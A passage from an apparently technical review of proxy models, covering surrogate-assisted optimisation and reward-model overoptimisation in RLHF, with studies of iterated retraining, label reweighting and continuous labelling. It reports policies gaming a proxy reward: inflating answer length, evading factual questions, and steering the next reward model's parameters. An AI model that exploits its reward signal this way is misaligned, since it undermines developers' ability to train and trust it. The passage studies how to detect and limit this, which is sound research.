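The rule has two weaknesses. When the local error is small, it can require true evaluations in well under half of the generations, although Jin and Sendhoff say that more than half should generally get them if the proxy has false minima. It also measures the wrong kind of error for a search that only ranks candidates. A proxy that overestimates every design by 15 points would choose the right parents, yet the rule would require more simulator runs. With a proxy fitted to comparisons, a designer would have to count wrongly ordered pairs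 instead.

Jin and Sendhoff tried the rule on a turbine blade, with one network predicting pressure loss and another the angle of the outgoing air. The search ran for 185 generations and called the simulator 874 times, so about 39% of the candidates got a true evaluation. A plain search with the same number of simulator calls reached a pressure loss of 0.113, compared with 0.110 with the proxies, and the angles were nearly identical. The search with proxies converged after about 120 generations, and Jin and Sendhoff estimated that it saved over 30% of the computing time. The patent gives only one result for each method, so the small difference in pressure loss could be chance.

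It also lists ten runs of generation-based control with weighted retraining, which used between 852 and 1,164 true evaluations. The run that used the most ended with the worst design. This is roughly what we would expect if the rule uses more evaluations when the proxy fits badly, but the extra evaluations did not bring that run's design up to the level of the others.

### Limiting how far the search can go

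Another approach is to limit the distance that the search travels between true evaluations. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (1998), adapted this from an older family of optimisation methods. The search may use the proxy freely within a certain radius of the current design, called the *trust region*. It then measures the true cost of the design it has found and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one:

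r = (true cost now − true cost of new design) / (true cost now − predicted cost of new design)

The search uses the proxy only within a certain radius of the current design. It adjusts that radius using r, the true drop in cost divided by the drop the proxy predicted. The radius grows if r is above about 0.75, shrinks if r is below about 0.10, and otherwise stays roughly the same. The search moves to the new design only if the true cost has fallen. For example, suppose the current cost is 100 and the proxy predicts 80 for the new design. If the true cost turns out to be 90, r is 0.5, so the search moves to the new design and the radius stays roughly the same.

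| True cost of new design | r | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.80 | Accept the design and widen the region |
| 90 | 0.50 | Accept the design and keep the region |
| 99 | 0.05 | Accept the design and narrow the region |
| 103 | −0.15 | Reject the design and narrow the region |

The radius also grows when the true improvement is larger than predicted, because this kind of proxy error doesn't hurt the search.

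Unlike the error rule, this method has a convergence proof. Under mild conditions, the search converges from any starting design to a point where no small change improves the true cost. The proxy must match both the value and the slope of the true cost at the current design, where the slope is how the cost responds to a small change in each design variable. The proxy is then accurate for small enough steps, so narrowing the region eventually produces a real improvement. The proof rules out convergence to a false optimum, but the search can still end at a mediocre local one. The slope condition is also demanding, because only some simulators can calculate slopes and a human expert who grades stories cannot.

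### A bound on the number of true evaluations

Most of this evidence comes from experiments on a few functions, but *Linear Evaluation Complexity of Surrogate-Assisted (1 + 1)-EA on OneMax* (Kramer, 2026) calculates how many true evaluations a search with a proxy should need. It studies OneMax, a very simple problem in which a design is a string of n bits and its true reward is the number of ones. The algorithm keeps one string, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and accepts the result if it is no worse.

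Without a proxy, this takes about e·n·ln n evaluations on average, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm comes from the end of the search, when only a few bits are still wrong and most mutations miss them. Kramer then adds a proxy with two properties. It judges a comparison between two strings correctly with a fixed probability γ, and the search makes k steps for each true evaluation. The expected number of true evaluations becomes

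(number without a proxy) / (γk)

If k grows in proportion to log n and γ stays constant, the logarithms cancel and the number of true evaluations grows only linearly with n. Kramer checked this by simulation with γ = 0.9 and k between 4 and 7, averaging over 200 runs. The proxy cut the true evaluations from 456 to 132 for 50 bits, a factor of 3.4, and from 28,831 to 4,971 for 1,600 bits, a factor of 5.8. Kramer claims a saving of more than tenfold, which these results do not support, but the number of true evaluations does grow close to linearly.

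The result depends mostly on the assumption that the accuracy γ does not depend on k. Under this assumption, the formula always gives a better result for a longer interval. It also treats a wrong prediction as a wasted step, when the search might instead accept a worse string. Coin tosses would get half of all comparisons right, so with k = 10 the formula implies that using them would cut the number of true evaluations to a fifth. A real search that accepted strings by coin toss would stay near n/2 ones and practically never finish.

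The bound also leaves out the true-reward evaluations made by a correction step, which in the algorithm as printed occur on a constant fraction of all steps. Including them would bring back the n log n growth. The analysis does make the useful point that a proxy needs only occasional checks if its errors are random and its accuracy does not decline. But a designer needs to know whether accuracy declines as the interval grows, and an analysis of OneMax with a fixed γ cannot show this.

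### From designs to policies

Pre-selection is probably the easiest of these methods to transfer to a neural policy. The policy could write many outputs, the proxy could discard most, and the policy could train only on outputs with a true label. SEAL's outer loop already trains only on edits whose effect the researchers have measured. If the model wrote 25 edits per passage and a proxy chose the five to test, the round would need no more inner training runs than before, and even with a bad proxy, no unmeasured edit would enter the training data. But the saving would be limited because every training example would still need a true label.

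Mistakes are easier to undo in engineering design than in policy training. A design is a short list of numbers, and an engineer who finds that the proxy overrated one can delete it and return to the best design the simulator has confirmed, losing little but computing time. Training a policy on a false reward changes its weights, and deleting the output that earned the reward does not change them back. The engineer has to restore a copy of the policy saved before the damage, which also discards anything useful it learned afterwards. Evolutionary search has a mild form of the same problem, since its covariance matrix also adapts to false scores, but the matrix is easy to reset.

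Developers could use a version of the trust-region test to decide when to restore the saved copy. After each stretch of training, they would compare the true improvement with the improvement the proxy predicted, and restore the copy if the true reward had fallen. The usual KL penalty is cruder because its strength does not depend on whether the proxy's last prediction was correct.

Estimating a policy's true reward takes many labels because it is an average over many outputs, whereas one simulator run gives the true cost of a design. Suppose the proxy predicts a gain of 5 points and individual grades have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 independent grades for the old policy and 100 for the new one, the standard error of the ratio r is about 0.57, so the test could hardly distinguish a ratio of 0.10 from one of 0.75. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 would take about 1,400 grades for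 each policy. Grading both policies on the same prompts would help. Training longer between checks would also help if it made the predicted gain larger, but it would give the policy more time to exploit the proxy.

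## A reward model that is never updated

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit the proxy once, then train against it for the whole run without collecting more labels. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes during this kind of training, and their curves are still the usual baseline.

### A model in place of the people

Tracking the true reward throughout training would take far too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score is the true reward by definition. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of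 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

One of their printed examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Gold scores vary irregularly like this on single questions, and a regular pattern appears only in the average over many questions.

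### The two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The average gain in gold reward then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small d.

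For best-of-n, the gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, which is at d = α/(2β). (One caption in the paper mislabels this distance as the maximum score.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 147 answers. It returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would require picking the best of 24 million answers.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

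| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Share of the peak gain at half that distance | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice that distance | 0% | 61% |

The coefficients of the two laws are not comparable, so values of α and β from one do not apply to the other. The exponential makes the second peak much more sensitive to α/β. If α/β is 4, that peak is at about 400 nats, and raising β by only 10% lowers it to about 195 nats. The same change would move the best-of-n peak from 4 nats to 3.3.

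### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, the policy can be optimized further before the gold reward peaks. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, but β fell as the proxy grew, which quickly moves the peak to a higher KL divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence that stronger policies don't need earlier recalibration.

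More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the researchers found no clean law for the coefficients. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, went back to this question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold reward a proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory gives a gain of order

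√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M. Doubling the labels justifies about 0.7 nats more movement, and ten times the labels about 2.3 nats, however many there were to begin with. The data can hardly tell the square root of log M from log M itself (for the smallest proxy, the fits explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance), but they clearly rule out growth with the square root of M, at 80.3%.

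This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to avoid recalibration by buying a very large set of labels at the start. But it applies only when someone picks the pairs to compare before learning anything about their rewards. The theorem doesn't cover labels on a partly trained policy's outputs, which may well be more useful.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward at that divergence. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as stopping early would. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

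Gold reward seems to hold up better in more recent runs with a KL penalty. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies for 600 steps against frozen proxies, and the gold reward levelled off without collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. They credit the penalty, and in one exploratory run a looser penalty did lead to a larger fall in gold reward. This is compatible with the 2022 result, since gold reward will plateau if the penalty holds the policy near the top of the curve.

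Despite the plateau, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. One policy's answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Policies trained against one of the two proxies also learned to avoid factual questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. One of these policies left 67% of factual questions unanswered, up from 10% before training. More labels also reduced the unmatched share of the proxy gain. With best-of-64 sampling, it fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

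### How far the policy can move

The peak in true reward is the latest point at which it makes sense to collect fresh labels, and the best point is usually earlier. Just before the peak, further training adds almost no true reward, while the policy keeps learning the proxy's errors.

The table above also shows that stopping too early loses less of the possible gain than stopping too late. Without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of reinforcement learning steps, so a designer who stops after half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the possible gain, and one who trains for twice the ideal number loses 39%. Training too long may also be hard to correct, since Ye and Benton found that overoptimisation is difficult to reverse. If the position of the peak is uncertain, it seems better to recalibrate early.

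The position of the peak is always uncertain, because α and β describe the true reward and can be estimated only from true labels, not from the proxy score. Measuring the true reward at a few points before the peak still leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the best-of-n example, suppose that individual gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that a designer buys 400 independent labels at d = 1 and another 400 at d = 1.5, then solves for α and β. If the estimate of β is off by one standard error, the estimated peak is at about 2.5 or 10 nats, depending on the direction of the error, instead of the correct 4.

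Borrowing coefficients from another project is risky too, because even the shape of the curve varies. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the proxy was a fixed rubric, the gold score on unfamiliar medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible shapes, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

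Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predicted how various edits to a reward model would change the gap between proxy and gold reward. Their ranking of the edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking had reversed for the edits they constructed for the experiment, but it held for real upgrades of the reward model. The forecast also requires gold scores for the current policy's outputs, so it reduces the need for true labels but doesn't eliminate it.

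### Refitting on the old labels

A proxy can be updated without buying new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) refit it on the original labels but give more weight to pairs that resemble the policy's current outputs. This directs the proxy's limited capacity to fitting those outputs.

The weight of a labelled pair of outputs A and B is

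w = [p_now(A) × p_now(B)] / [p_start(A) × p_start(B)]

where p_now and p_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to each output. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair counts 1.5 times. Averaged over enough old pairs, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. The probability that a judge prefers A to B cancels out of the ratio, so the method assumes that the judges' standards have not changed.

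The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Label pairs from the starting policy and fit the proxy as usual.
2. Train the policy against the proxy on 100,000 outputs.
3. Compute the weight of every labelled pair.
4. Refit the proxy, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
5. Move the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, reset the parts of the training algorithm that had adapted to the old proxy, and return to step 2.

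Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests, again with a gold model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of the policy's outputs that the gold model preferred to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | No refit | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
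| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

These gains on summaries are large for about 19% more computing time, but it is doubtful how much of them comes from the reweighting. The raw weights vary widely, so the researchers capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. After that, no pair's weight can increase by more than 0.23%. Pairs that the policy now almost never generates lose somewhat more weight (a ratio of e^−200 becomes about 0.82), but these steps remove most of the correction.

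The ablations suggest the same thing. In a single run on summaries with Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference point while keeping the old proxy reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. The new proxies therefore added 1.1 and 4.2 points, but results for this model varied by almost three points between random seeds. The paper does not report a refit with every weight set to 1, which would have been the natural control.

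Ackermann and colleagues also varied the interval between refits. Refitting after every 100,000 outputs worked better than after every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect that the value network, which estimates expected reward and which they reset at each refit, takes time to become accurate again. If so, the result reflects the disruption from restarting the algorithm more than how fast a proxy goes out of date.

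### Where reweighting runs out

Weights can only change how much each existing label counts. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the starting policy could never produce some output that the current policy writes, the ratio is undefined and the old labels hold no direct evidence about that output. Language models formally avoid this problem because they give every possible text a probability above zero, but a dataset contains only what the starting policy happened to write. If the policy's answers have grown from 218 to 847 tokens, the dataset will contain few like them, whatever the weights.

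Well before coverage disappears, the weights concentrate on a few pairs. The effective sample size, a common measure of this concentration, is roughly the number of labels divided by the average squared weight. Chen and colleagues show that the average squared weight grows exponentially with the length of the text when each token contributes an independent ratio. If the average squared ratio is 1.05 per token and a pair of summaries has 100 tokens in total, the 278,496 pairs in Ackermann and colleagues' dataset would have an effective sample size of about 2,100, close to the threshold below which Gao and colleagues' proxies learned almost nothing. With 200 tokens per pair, the effective sample size would be 16.

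*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a real case in which answers to mathematics problems were reweighted to estimate how best-of-n sampling would perform. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 problems at n = 1 to about 25 at n = 256. Sampling at n = 256 is only 4.5 nats from sampling at n = 1, about as far as the peak in the worked example.

Raw weights correct for the policy's movement but reduce the effective sample size. Flattening them almost to 1 restores most of the sample size but leaves very little correction. Reweighting works best for small movements, where the old proxy is already fairly accurate. Larger movements require new labels, collected either over rounds of retraining or for the outputs that the old data cover worst.

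The weights may be more useful as an alarm. Computing them doesn't require true labels, and a collapse in the effective sample size shows that the policy has left the region where anyone has checked the proxy. Some alarms would be false, because a policy can also change in ways that affect neither reward.

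## Retraining the reward model in rounds

Once a policy has moved too far for reweighted labels to help, someone has to label its current outputs. Iterated training on human preferences repeats the loop of labelling, refitting and training, with people comparing outputs of the latest policy in each round. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that rounds are usually few, with many comparisons collected in each, because updating a language model is expensive.

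### From video games to weekly updates

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions while people continued to compare new clips of the agent.

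Labelling slowed as training went on. For Atari, the first 500 comparisons came from an untrained agent, and after T million frames the labelling rate was roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5). On this schedule, the first 5 million frames get about as many labels as the next 10 million, and as the 20 million after that. The researchers wanted a good predictor from the start but still had to adapt it as the agent reached new situations. For Atari, they also trained the predictor on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight.

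In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. This was a harsh test of one-off labelling, because an untrained agent moves at random and its clips contain hardly any good play. But a language model's first outputs are already fluent, so labels on them cover much more of what the trained policy will write.

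Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters, with updates roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose between pairs of replies. The team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little data, and the trained policies produced the high-scoring replies needed to fill that gap.

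A test of retraining in rounds compared two policies trained with identical settings. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models. The other's learned from the same number, split evenly between early models, best-of-n sampling and the regularly updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Because the amount of data was the same, the gain must have come from better data, although best-of-n sampling may account for some of it. The experiment did not vary the retraining schedule, so it provides no evidence that a week is the right interval.

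Comparisons were also harder in later rounds. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the early models but only 67% of those from the updated policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, which would narrow the data, so Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers several snapshots of their policies at once.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) ran two rounds with an agent that built towers on request, adding new labels to the old ones. It left open how best to interleave labelling and training.

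### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, made the first systematic study of how overoptimisation changes across rounds. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward, in this case one with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. Each round had four steps:

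1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. The researchers fitted a new proxy, starting from the same base model every time.
3. They trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.
4. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model.

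They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every design. One seed took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor, and scoring with the gold model took another 18 hours.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, eventually falling below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from their first version kept a positive gold reward even at those distances. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after the third, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

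Fresh labels may still have been useful even as the gains flattened. The second round doubles a pool of 1,000 labels, while the fourth adds only a third to a pool of 3,000, so we would expect smaller gains anyway. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wolf and colleagues report the same pattern for most of their methods, and only some of those methods pooled labels.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, so the researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They put both on a common scale and calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy rose again at high KL divergence in every round, and it rose fastest in the first. However, the measure doesn't account for which answer received which score, so a proxy that assigned the gold model's scores to the wrong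 answers would still have a discrepancy of zero.

### Which labels to keep

Wolf and colleagues fitted each proxy to all the labels so far, to only the latest 1,000, or to a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round. Using all the labels worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did slightly better than the latest 1,000 labels.

The runs that used only the latest labels are the best evidence that the policy's movement mattered. Each proxy in those runs had 1,000 labels, the same as in the first round, so the improvement must have come from which outputs were labeled. The extra benefit of pooling seems to come mostly from having more labels, since the mixed sample also covered every round but gained little.

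Some of that benefit may be unrelated to drift, because the first-round proxies had half of the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed. A single round with 4,000 labels from the starting policy would have been a useful control.

Pooling comparisons across rounds is safe here because the gold model never changes, whereas SEAL's labels become outdated. Pooling requires modest extra computation, since over four rounds the proxies train on a total of 10,000 comparisons instead of 4,000. That is nearly always worthwhile when each label takes an expert's time.

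### Whether to keep old proxies

Another way to carry information forward is to keep the old proxies and combine them. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the proxies' scores, using the lowest score, and averaging the networks' weights to make a single proxy. Suppose three proxies give an answer 2.0, 1.8 and 0.2. The average is 1.3, while the cautious rule gives 0.2, so an answer has to satisfy every proxy to earn a high reward. (The scores need a common scale first.)

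With the smaller proxies, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest proxy alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both performed nearly as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round. A likely reason for the weak results is that the older proxies were never trained on outputs like the current policy's, so their scores for these outputs are unreliable. Combining scores also requires running every old proxy on every output, whereas pooling the labels trains a single proxy on the same information.

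### Restarting or continuing the policy

The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference.

| Where each round starts | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The first version of the policy | Improved every round, with the least overoptimisation |
| A blend of the weights from the start and end of the previous round | Improved on average, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover |
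| The end of the previous round | Overoptimised again in round 2; average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

The policies that continued from the previous round had proxies fitted to the mixed sample. Policies that restarted with the same kind of data improved every round, so the data did not cause the problem. Blending worked much better with the larger proxy, probably in part because larger proxies cause less damage even without blending.

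Restarting is safer because the new proxy still learns from labels on the old policy's bad outputs, while the new policy starts from weights that were never trained to produce them. A better proxy alone may not repair a damaged policy, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces. Suppose the first version writes a useful kind of answer once in ten attempts and the damaged one writes it once in a million. In 100,000 outputs, the first version would produce it about 10,000 times and the damaged one probably never, leaving the proxy no examples to reward. Wolf and colleagues did find that prolonged training had made the continuing policies' outputs less varied.

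Restarting the policy each round discards the previous round's training. After four rounds, a restarted policy has had 6,000 training steps, while a continuing one has had 24,000 for the same total compute. Restarting therefore limits how far the policy can progress. However, it needs no extra labels, so it adds relatively little to the total cost when labels are the main expense.

When Ackermann and colleagues kept training the same policy after each refit, its results mostly improved. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, even if the gold reward had already collapsed, and they stress that stopping early is important when the policy doesn't restart. With a restart, a round that runs too long mostly wastes computing, but without one it can ruin every later round. A designer who doesn't restart the policy therefore needs shorter intervals between refits, or enough true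 labels during each round to know when to stop. Wolf and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps or labels per round, so their study can't show how short the intervals should be.

### Whether the rounds settle down

Ideally, retraining would reach a *performatively stable* proxy, one that stays the same when refitted to the outputs of a policy trained against it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated retraining converges quickly to such a proxy if the fitting loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and a small change in the proxy causes only a small change in the policy's outputs.

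Reinforcement learning generally breaks the last condition. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is its proxy reward. The study used β = 0.0001, so a lead of 0.01 in proxy reward would multiply one output's odds over another by e^100. If a refit reversed that lead, the ideal policy would switch almost entirely from one output to the other. With β = 0.1, the same lead would change the odds by only about 10%. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, but a stronger penalty should make successive rounds more alike.

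A stable proxy can still be inaccurate. It is the best fit to the outputs its own policy produces, but it may be badly wrong about better outputs that the policy never produces.

### Retraining as a two-player game

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat retraining as a game. Most of their paper is about learned simulators, in which an agent can exploit errors in the simulated physics, but they apply the same framework to reward models. One player chooses a proxy R̂, and the other chooses a policy π that makes the proxy as wrong as possible about the true reward R:

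min over R̂ of max over π of |V(π, R) − V(π, R̂)|

Here V(π, R) is the average reward the policy π earns under the reward R. In this account, the policy's exploitation of the proxy is useful because it shows people which outputs to label next.

The framework gives two kinds of guarantee. The first limits how wrong the proxy can be about any policy. For a reward model, it comes down to

error about the policy ≤ κ × average error on the labelled distribution

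where κ is a number such that no policy under consideration produces any output more than κ times as often as it occurs in the labelled data. Best-of-100 sampling, for example, can make an output at most 100 times as common as before. If the labels come from the starting policy and the proxy's average error is 0.05, the bound is 5, which is useless if rewards run from 0 to 1. With labels from the best-of-100 policy itself and the same average error, κ is 1 for that policy and the bound is 0.05. As the policy moves away from the labelled outputs, κ grows, and fresh labels bring it back down.

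The bound also gives a reason to keep old labels. If a quarter of the data comes from each of four policies, κ is at most 4 for each, so a restarted policy can't easily return to an old exploit. In the AlpacaFarm study, though, mixing data from different rounds without adding labels helped only slightly.

The second guarantee is that the game converges. Dann and colleagues prove that the players' strategies, averaged over all rounds, approach an equilibrium in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy. The proof assumes that both players use *no-regret* methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. It also requires the payoff to be convex for the model and concave for the sampling distribution, which a KL penalty keeps near a reference. Idealised players meet these conditions, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

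Even under these assumptions, the guarantee is weak when there are only a few rounds. For standard no-regret methods, the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee also applies to the average of all the proxies, not the latest one. For reward models, this means averaging the scores from every round's proxy, which gave no clear benefit in the runs with smaller proxies.

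Dann and colleagues suggest that iterated preference training is arguably an attempt to solve their objective. But the policy in ordinary training maximises the proxy reward, not the proxy's error, so it finds outputs the proxy overrates and misses those the proxy underrates. If the proxy undervalues short answers, the policy will stop writing them, and nobody will label any. To search for both kinds of error, a policy would need the true reward, which only labels can provide.

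The absolute gap is also a stricter target than training requires, because it includes any constant overestimate, which would not change what the policy learns.

The experiments cover only simulated control tasks. In the fairest comparison, two methods each had a million steps in the real environment to learn a simulator, and new policies then trained entirely inside the learned simulator. With the error-seeking method, these policies came close to the best possible real performance on all four tasks, while the standard method failed on three. But too much emphasis on errors did harm. On a simulated hopping robot, the error in the important regions was 0.077 when the weight of the targeted samples was capped at 3, compared with 0.119 when it was capped at 10. The method also requires control over where samples are taken. The researchers leave tests on language models to future work.

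*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) gives a less hopeful account, using a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. People label the policy's outputs, so the policy influences what the next reward model learns. The paper describes a form of collapse, unique to iterated training, in which the policy steers the reward model's parameters. Labelling outputs from several policies at once, as Bai and colleagues did for variety, would probably limit how much any one policy could steer the next reward model.

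## One-off, periodic and continuous labelling compared

Retraining in rounds takes a lot of compute because each round trains new models. Adjusting the existing models slightly after every batch of labels would avoid this. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares one-off, periodic and continuous labelling using the same prompts and judge.

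The policy started as a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, Google's open-weight language model, trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The true reward came from a simulator, a much larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. For each pair of responses, the simulator converted their scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and drew the winner at random with that probability, so its labels were noisy. The 200,000 training prompts came in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. The *win rate* is the average probability, over 1,000 unseen prompts, that the simulator prefers the trained policy's response to the starting policy's, so 50% means no improvement.

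### The four schedules

In one-off labelling, the starting policy wrote pairs of responses, and the simulator labelled them all before training began. The team then fitted a reward model to these labels and trained the policy against it, saving a copy of the policy every 160 updates and keeping the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 tuning prompts. With 200,000 labels, choosing among some 20 copies took about 20,000 further judgements from the simulator, which the label count does not include.

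**Periodic.** After every 400 batches (25,600 labels), the team used all the labels so far to train a new reward model and a new policy from their original starting points. The new policy wrote the responses for the next 400 batches. Pooling the labels and restarting the policy were the two choices that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' study.

**Continuous.** The reward model and policy both carry on from where they were, and each batch goes through four steps:

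1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The simulator compares two of the 16, picked at random.
3. The reward model makes one small update on the 64 new labels.
4. The policy trains on the labelled pair and on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then does the same kind of training on 64 more prompts without new labels.

**Continuous with an ensemble.** The fourth algorithm changes step 2 so that the simulator receives the pair of responses on which 100 versions of the reward model disagree most. The versions share one large network and differ only in small added networks, which make the whole model less than 5% bigger. Each version combines a fixed random function with a part that learns from the labels. Training tends to cancel out the random function on familiar responses, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about unfamiliar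 ones.

Disagreement is measured by the variance of the predicted choice probability across versions. If four versions all give response A a 50% chance of beating B, the variance is zero and the label would be close to random. If they give 10%, 90%, 20% and 80%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.125 and the label will show which versions are wrong. For one prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

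*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had already used an ensemble to choose which pairs to label, but the labels updated only the reward model. In the new work the policy changes too, so the pairs worth labelling also change.

### Why continuous updating used to collapse

Earlier continuous algorithms improved for a while, and then their win rate fell sharply. Lowering the learning rate delayed the fall, and a designer could always go back to a saved policy, but both remedies limited the final win rate. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive constant ε, the *affirmative nudge*, to the signal for each response:

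signal for A = P(A over B) − 1/2 + ε

A positive signal makes the response more likely, and a negative one less likely. The policy trains on every pair in both orders. If the proxy gives A an 80% chance of beating B, A's signal is +0.3 and B's is −0.3 before the nudge. Adding a nudge of ε = 0.05 (an invented value) to both changes them to +0.35 and −0.25.

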